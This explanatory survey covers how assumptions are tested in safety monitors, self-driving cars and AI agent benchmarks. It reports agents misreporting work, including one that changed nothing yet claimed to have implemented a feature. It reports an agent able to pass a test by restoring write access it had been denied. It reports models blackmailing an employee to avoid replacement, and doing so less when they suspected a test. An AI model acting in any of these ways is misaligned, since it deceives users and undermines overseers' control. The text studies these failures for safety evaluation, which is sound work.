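A stricter monitor catches more dangerous cases but also interrupts the system more often when nothing is wrong. Dario and colleagues use three measures from *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022). An image counts as dangerous if the network misses the runway or marks it in the wrong place. Safety gain is the proportion of dangerous images that the monitor rejects, residual hazard is the proportion of dangerous images it accepts, and availability cost is the proportion of safe images it rejects.

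False alarms are a bigger problem when danger is rare. Suppose a monitor detects 90% of dangerous situations and raises a false alarm in 1% of safe ones. If one situation in 10,000 is dangerous, then in a million situations the monitor detects 90 of the 100 dangerous ones and raises 9,999 false alarms, about 111 for each correct alarm. Designers may respond by weakening the safeguard, as Uber did when it delayed emergency braking by one second.

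A yes-or-no alarm can also hide uncertainty. *CUBICS* (2026) points out that monitors usually report only whether a condition is violated, though this may be unclear, for example when it is hard to say whether the current weather counts as rain.

### Why a safe fallback needs assumptions too

When a monitor raises an alarm, the system has to respond safely, and the safe response depends on the situation. The AMLAS car assumes that its driver is awake, paying attention and able to take over in time. If it enters an unlit tunnel at 60 mph and the driver needs five seconds to take control, it will travel about 134 m before the driver has control. Uber relied on its operator in Tempe in the same way.

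Pulling over or stopping can also be dangerous. Cruise's car dragged a pedestrian during a manoeuvre meant to get it out of traffic, and Waymo's cars blocked junctions in San Francisco while waiting for remote staff. A company can keep its cars out of some of these situations, as Waymo did when it withdrew from freeways, but a car already in one still needs a fallback.

The monitor may also fail under the same conditions as the system it protects. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) note in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that a monitor for a self-driving car often needs AI to perceive other vehicles. They recommend several layers of different monitors, with simple, conventionally engineered ones as the last line of defence. A light sensor suits such a layer well because it does not depend on the pedestrian detector, but it cannot detect when the detector has missed someone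 in good light.

### Do teams find the assumptions that matter?

Most of the evidence comes from individual cases. Hong and colleagues used STPA to find hazards that they think they would otherwise have missed, such as the app recommending trails in ecologically sensitive areas. But their position paper has only one worked example, and no other team analysed the same app without STPA. Bloomfield and Rushby cite work by Jatho and colleagues, who used STPA on a drug-prescription monitoring system and on face recognition in criminal justice, and found previously unrecognised hazards in both. Neither result shows how many important hazards the analysts missed.

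A comparison by EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, came closer to a proper test. Analysts applied several methods to a safety system at a nuclear plant without knowing about an incident that had already happened there. According to Nancy Leveson, only the STPA analysis found the scenario behind the incident. That is encouraging, but it is one incident, and Leveson developed STPA.

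Writing down an assumption can be useful in itself. When Gaaloul and colleagues worked with the satellite's engineers to state their assumptions, they found discrepancies between the design documents and the model, and the engineers corrected the documents.

Even specialists often leave important assumptions out of their papers. In *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025) collected 423 assumptions from 104 papers that offer guarantees about systems such as robots and vehicles. Only 8.5% of the labels they gave these assumptions concerned sensing or perception, compared with 53.8% for modelling. Papers rarely stated assumptions about neural networks, even when the system used one. The survey covers only academic papers, so it does not show what companies record internally.

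Companies also need to act on the assumptions they find. Uber had good reason to know that people cross streets outside crosswalks, but it had not designed its software to account for this. A hazard analysis might have recorded that weakness, but Uber would still have had to decide to fix it.

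## Tests that change the environment before deployment

A team that has listed its assumptions can test them by making one false at a time, keeping the task and scoring the same, and comparing the results with the original run. For Uber's car, the test could have been a simulated pedestrian crossing far from any crosswalk. SAIL-ON and ARC-AGI-3 test whether an agent can learn new rules, but this method also works on tasks that a system can already do.

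### Breaking one assumption at a time

Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, applied the method to agents that work through a command line. Each task has an instruction I, an environment E and a grader G, which is a script that checks the outcome. The researchers replaced E with a changed environment E′ and measured the gap

Δ = P(I, E, G) − P(I, E′, G)

where P is the share of attempts that succeed.

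A random change to a computer may have no effect on a task or may make it impossible, so the researchers' software starts from successful runs by GPT-5.5 and identifies what they relied on, such as being able to write to a certain folder. It then breaks one of these assumptions, for example by making the folder read-only. It keeps the changed task only if the original reference solution now fails, an adapted solution works, and GPT-5.5 succeeds at least once.

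On the easiest of three sets of tasks, all seven models did worse after the change:

| Model | Original | Changed | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% | 74.5% | 22.5 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5% | 61.9% | 32.6 |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7% | 74.7% | 18.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4% | 74.2% | 15.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6% | 29.4% | 49.2 |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9% | 35.5% | 36.4 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5% | 23.6% | 40.9 |

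A developer choosing by the original scores would prefer GPT-5.4-mini to Kimi-2.6, but Kimi-2.6 did much better on the changed tasks.

Telling the agents about the change in advance recovered 72% of the gap on average, so most of the loss came from having to work out what was different. Agents that noticed the change did not always revise their plans. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 both recognised it in about 80% of runs, but GPT-5.5 revised its plan in 78% of runs and Grok-4.20 in only 47%. Grok-4.20 and the other weak models more often repeated an approach that had already failed.

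These gaps do not measure how often real changes would stop an agent, because the researchers chose the tasks partly by how much each change hurt a weaker model. The scoring is also questionable, because an agent can pass the read-only test by restoring its own write access. On a company's computer, somebody may have removed that access on purpose.

Developers can also train models on changed tasks. A small Qwen model trained only on ordinary tasks solved 11.1% of the changed ones. When changed versions replaced half of its training tasks, it solved 29.5% and did slightly better on ordinary tasks. On a harder set, its score on the changed versions rose only from 2.7% to 5.0%.

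### Searching for failures in a driving simulator

A car's surroundings can vary in so many ways that nobody can test every combination. REAL, the framework of Bennaceur and colleagues, searches for combinations that cause failures:

1. Developers write a grammar, a set of rules for building a scenario from an actor, an environment and a behaviour. One possible result is a child crossing from left to right in fog.
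2. An evolutionary algorithm generates scenarios and favours those that lead to collisions, late braking or unnecessary braking.
3. A driving simulator runs each scenario and records what the car does.
4. A failure counts only if the scenario is admissible, meaning that it is physically plausible and within the conditions in which the car is meant to work.

If θ is the set of properties that defines a scenario, a failure counts when

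D(θ), S ⊭ R and Φ(D(θ)) = true

Here ⊭ means "does not entail", and Φ is the test of admissibility. The researchers expected the car to handle 50% fog, but treated failures in extreme fog as a sign that they had not stated the car's limits clearly enough. Φ is therefore a judgement about the world. A team that ruled out 50% fog would report fewer failures without making the car safer.

The researchers tested a car that combined a standard image detector with a fixed braking rule. It consistently failed to detect children with enough confidence to brake, while its detection of adults was more stable. They then tried several repairs:

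- Further training on 1,000 images of children cut collisions from 100% to 0% in the scenarios that had failed in normal weather. In 50% fog, successful braking rose from 0% to 100%.
- Further training on about 50 examples of failures had almost no effect.
- A new braking rule slowed the car gently at 30% confidence and braked fully above 85%. Collisions with children fell from 100% to 8%, or two in 25 runs.
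- A larger detector was more accurate but took 7.22 milliseconds per image instead of 5.62. The researchers blame this delay for late braking at short distances.

The last explanation is doubtful, because a car at 50 km/h travels only about 2 cm in the extra 1.6 milliseconds. The samples were also small. Two collisions in 25 runs are consistent with a true collision rate from about 1% to 26%, and the original fog experiment had only five runs for each type of pedestrian.

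Bennaceur and colleagues' search covers only properties that somebody has put in the grammar, so they do not claim that it is complete. Their experiments varied the weather and the pedestrian's size, clothing, distance and direction, so they could not have revealed a problem with dogs or with a pedestrian who falls over. Negating written assumptions is one way to find properties missing from the grammar. The researchers also did not compare REAL with random testing or with another requirements process, so it is unclear how many more failures REAL finds.

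### Agents that expect a clean start

Tests of language-model agents usually start from a tidy environment. In *ComplexMCP*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) varied the starting state across 47 tasks in simulated apps for shopping, messaging, booking flights and other activities. The agents had 315 tools, many of which worked only after another tool had been used. For example, an agent might have to unblock a contact before sending a message.

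A number called a seed determines what each app contains at the start and which tool calls fail. Testers can change the seed to create a new situation or reuse an earlier seed to repeat its situation exactly. To pass, an agent has to make every required change to the apps and no others.

Gemini 3 Flash did best among the models, with a success rate of 55.31%. Gemini 3 Pro scored 44.67%, GLM-4.7 42.55%, Claude Opus 4 41.84% and GPT-5.1 19.14%. Three volunteers with experience of agents, given the same tools and instructions and one attempt at each task, scored 93.61%.

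The researchers call the most common failure the "clean-slate" bias. In one case, a shopping cart still held a banana from an earlier session. The agent assumed the cart was empty, added the items the user wanted and checked out, so it bought the banana too. One call to list the cart's contents would have corrected the assumption. No tool reported an error, because a checkout is supposed to buy everything in the cart.

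Other agents stopped too early. GPT-5.1 often ended a task after a temporary error and output a polite explanation of why it could not finish. It averaged 2.55 valid tool calls per task, while the volunteers made about ten.

All these models date from 2025 or earlier, but newer ones also struggle with what they find at the start. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Residual*, collected 198 unsuccessful attempts at programming and command-line tasks. In each case, an earlier agent had submitted the work as complete, but it failed hidden tests. A second agent then received the original request and the files as the first had left them, without being told about the earlier attempt. These are the results on the programming tasks:

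| Model | Clean start | Starting from failed work |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 72.2% | 20.0% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 68.9% | 15.4% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 65.6% | 33.5% |
| Kimi K2.8 Preview | 57.8% | 13.0% |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 51.1% | 30.6% |

Unlike the shopping agent, these agents all inspected the earlier changes, but they generally accepted the work instead of comparing it with the request. Depending on the model, 59% to 88% of the failed runs ended with the same tests failing as at the start. In one run, Gemini 3.8 Flash looked at the files, ran the project's own tests, changed nothing and reported that it had implemented the feature. The same model had passed all 11 of the missing tests when it started from scratch.

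The agents in *SWE-Residual* had to discover for themselves that somebody had already tried the task, as they would if another program passed them work marked as finished. A real user might mention the earlier attempt, which could help the agent.

### When the environment changes halfway through a task

An agent can check the state correctly and still be wrong later because the state has changed. *STT-Arena* (Hui, Xu and colleagues, 2026) has 227 tasks in which the environment changes while the agent is working. For example, the price of a flight may rise before the agent books it, or a route may close. Some tasks become impossible, and the agent passes these only if it recognises this and tells the user.

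Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest overall score, 35.39%. The other models tested were GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a range of open models, the best of which was DeepSeek-V3.2 with 32.16%. Four models were also tested on versions of the tasks in which nothing changed. All four did better on these versions, and their ranking was different.

In many failed runs, the agent kept acting as if the environment had not changed. After a route closed, one agent repeatedly tried to use it instead of checking what had happened. Others noticed a problem but misjudged the cause, for example by treating a legal restriction as a technical fault. Some successfully changed their plan but never checked whether the new plan met the user's needs.

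*EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal and Singh, 2026) tested newer models on tasks where a value changes after the agent has seen it. When booking clinic appointments, Claude Opus 5 completed none of 16 tasks without help. With a reminder to check the source again, it completed two, and when shown the updated value, it completed 15. In this case, a scaffold that fetched the current value just before each booking would have helped far more than an extra line in the prompt.

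But Opus 5 did not need help with insurance claims, where it checked again on its own and succeeded in all ten tasks. Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded in only one of the ten, but in nine when it was shown the current policy again. These samples are small, but the Opus 5 results suggest developers can't assume that an agent that checks for changes in one job will do so in another.

### Injecting faults

Developers can also make tools fail on purpose with a fault injector, software that sits between the agent and its tools. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) describes an injector that, for each call, randomly passes on the real result, returns an error message or alters the result. The faults include timeouts, refusals because of too many requests, and partial responses.

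Fault injection makes rare events common enough to study. If each call has a 20% chance of a fault, an agent that makes ten calls per task will encounter at least one fault in about 89% of tasks (1 − 0.8^10). The developer can then see how the agent recovers without waiting for a real service to fail.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, injected faults at this rate while testing 15 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. In a separate test, they changed the names and formats of the data that tools returned. They measured how much of its ordinary accuracy an agent kept:

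robustness = min(accuracy with changes / ordinary accuracy, 1)

Most models scored close to 1 in both tests, without the large drops seen in the other experiments, because these changes were easier to handle. A timeout is obvious, and trying again often works. A renamed field still contains the same information. By contrast, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues chose changes that would defeat the agent's usual plan, and the leftover banana produced no error. A company that tests only with timeouts may therefore overestimate how well its agent copes with changes that are harder to notice.

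The models that Rabanser and colleagues tested were more sensitive to the wording of the request. Many did noticeably worse when the researchers rephrased an instruction without changing its meaning.

### What the tests themselves assume

A test environment also has hard-coded assumptions, and an agent can do well because those assumptions suit it. *ComplexMCP* put the descriptions of all its tools in the prompt, which took about 30,000 tokens. When software instead selected the 60 tools that seemed most relevant to the request, Gemini 3 Flash's success rate fell from 55.31% to 27.65%. The selection probably left out tools for intermediate steps that the request didn't mention. An organisation with thousands of tools can't put them all in a prompt, so the 55.31% success rate may be a poor guide to the agent's performance there.

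Many tests also assume that tools return true results, although agents often accept false ones. Others include a simulated user. In *STT-Arena*, a Qwen model played the user and could answer the agent's questions. Every model tested did worse without the simulated user, and an agent that runs overnight may have nobody to ask.

The grader can also mark a correct answer wrong. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) checked failure verdicts in five benchmarks and found that 15.3% of those verdicts were wrong, with a 95% interval of 10.4% to 22.0%. About two-thirds of the wrong verdicts were mistakes by the grader, and the rest came from broken tasks. In one task, an agent correctly listed five posts that recommended a single book, but the grader marked the answer wrong. Other tasks relied on websites that had since shut down or started blocking automated visitors. If the same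 share of failure verdicts were wrong for an agent that scored 60%, its real score would be about 66%, assuming the grader had not passed any wrong answers.

In 2025, Cuadron and colleagues found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, a popular test of customer-service agents. When Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26, agents were more accurate and seemed to judge their own work better, because confidence in correct work no longer counted as overconfidence.

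*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest of these audits, in which Claude Opus 4.7 inspected 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The paper reports major faults in 25.7% of tasks overall, with rates of 20.6% for agent tasks and 42.2% for safety tasks. One type of fault is an instruction to look through a project's version history on a machine that lacks the necessary program. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026), which presents a similar auditing tool, also lists contradictory instructions and graders that allow too much or too little numerical error.

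The 25.7% figure is approximate. In a check with Claude Opus 4.6, the auditing software found 14 of 21 faults that the maintainers of one benchmark had independently fixed. Across three benchmarks with known faults, 41% to 58% of its findings clearly matched a known fault. Some of the other findings may have been real faults that nobody had listed.

Changing the environment adds a risk of grading errors. Suppose an agent cannot write to the usual folder, so it saves a correct report somewhere else and tells the user where. A grader that checks only the usual folder will fail the agent. Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues checked that at least one adapted solution would pass each test, but other reasonable solutions might still fail.

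### Answers to questions and behaviour in tests

In some safety tests, the model has no working environment. It reads a description of a situation and says what it would do, or chooses from a list of actions. Using these answers to predict how an agent will behave assumes that the model would act the same way with tools and a scaffold. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) call this assumption scaffold-generalization in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*.

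Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young give several reasons to doubt that a model's answers to a questionnaire predict how it will behave as an agent. A questionnaire might state in one sentence that a company is about to replace the model and that the model could secretly copy itself. An agent would have to gather the same facts from emails, chats and files, and would have no list of options to choose from. It would also act over many steps and see the results of each one. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite experiments in which models refused harmful requests in a chat but carried them out as agents. They describe this evidence as preliminary, and developers may still learn something from a model's answers. But a developer who wants to know how an agent will behave should test it with the scaffold it will use.

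Even a realistic test can give misleading results if the model recognises that it is being tested. In a 2025 experiment by Anthropic, models acting as a company's email agent could blackmail an employee to avoid being replaced. Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail 55.1% of the time when it stated that the situation was real, compared with 6.5% when it stated that it was in a test.

This comparison does not prove that recognising the test changed the model's behaviour, since the runs may have differed in other ways. Anthropic's researchers found stronger evidence later that year. When they suppressed internal activity in Claude Sonnet 4.5 associated with recognising tests, the model misbehaved more often in some tests.

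Whether a model recognises a test probably matters more when the test measures conduct than when it measures ability. A model that suspects it is being tested can decide not to blackmail anyone, but it can't work out from that suspicion which folder is missing. It may still check its work more carefully than in ordinary use. Developers can make tests harder to recognise by basing them on real work, and can compare the results with records of what agents do after release.

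### What a thousand test trips can miss

Suppose a car's software relies on a premise that is false on one trip in 10,000. The chance that 1,000 randomly chosen test trips all avoid the problem is

(1 − 1/10,000)^1,000 ≈ 0.905

The test will therefore miss the problem about 90% of the time. Once a fleet makes 100,000 trips a day, the premise will be false about ten times a day. The company would need about 30,000 test trips to have a 95% chance of seeing the problem even once.

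This calculation assumes the trips are independent, but rare conditions often come in clusters. Before the San Francisco power cut, a sample of ordinary trips would have included few dark traffic signals and been of little use in predicting how many cars would need help at once.

Directed search can find a rare problem with far fewer tests because it concentrates on conditions where failure seems likely. The share of its tests that fail is therefore not the failure rate on the road, which also depends on how often those conditions occur. If a car fails in half of its test encounters with children in fog, and one trip in 10,000 includes such an encounter, the company should expect about one such failure in 20,000 trips.

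No search will cover a condition that nobody has thought of. Staged release can, because the company gives new software to a small part of the fleet and expands only if the results are good. For the premise that fails once in 10,000 trips, the numbers would be:

| Share of fleet | Trips per day | Expected failures per day | Time for a 95% chance of seeing one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 0.1 | 30 days |
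| 10% | 10,000 | 1 | 3 days |
| 100% | 100,000 | 10 | 7 hours |

A small release takes longer to reveal the problem but limits the harm while the company responds. If the company takes a day to withdraw the software after the first failure, a full release would lead to about ten more failures, while a release to 1% of the fleet would have a one-in-ten chance of another failure.

The first stage has to last long enough, and include the right conditions, for failures to appear. Waymo's first known school-bus failure came at least three weeks after it released the software responsible, so a two-week trial could have missed the problem. A winter trial in Phoenix would reveal little about how a car handles snow. The company also has to notice the failures, which is harder when an agent buys something the user didn't want than when a car hits a pole.

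| Method | What it is good at finding | What it can miss | Does it give a failure rate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | Common failures | Rare conditions | Yes, if the tests resemble real use |
| Directed search | Rare combinations of known conditions | Conditions outside the grammar | Only with data on how often the conditions occur |
| Fault injection | Poor recovery from known types of fault | Faults that nobody thought to inject | Only with data on how often the faults occur |
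| Staged release | Problems that nobody predicted | Conditions absent from the trial, and failures that nobody notices | Yes, for the places and period of the trial |

Rabanser and colleagues suggest that organisations set minimum scores for consistency and safety before moving an agent from an isolated trial to real work. They also recommend stricter requirements for agents that act without human approval. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time may be useful if a person reviews its work but unacceptable if it issues refunds on its own.

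Unlike the other methods, staged release exposes customers and passers-by to faults that developers have not yet found. A refund may be an adequate remedy for a mistaken grocery order, but if a car cannot detect children in fog, developers need to find that fault in a simulator or on a closed track before release.
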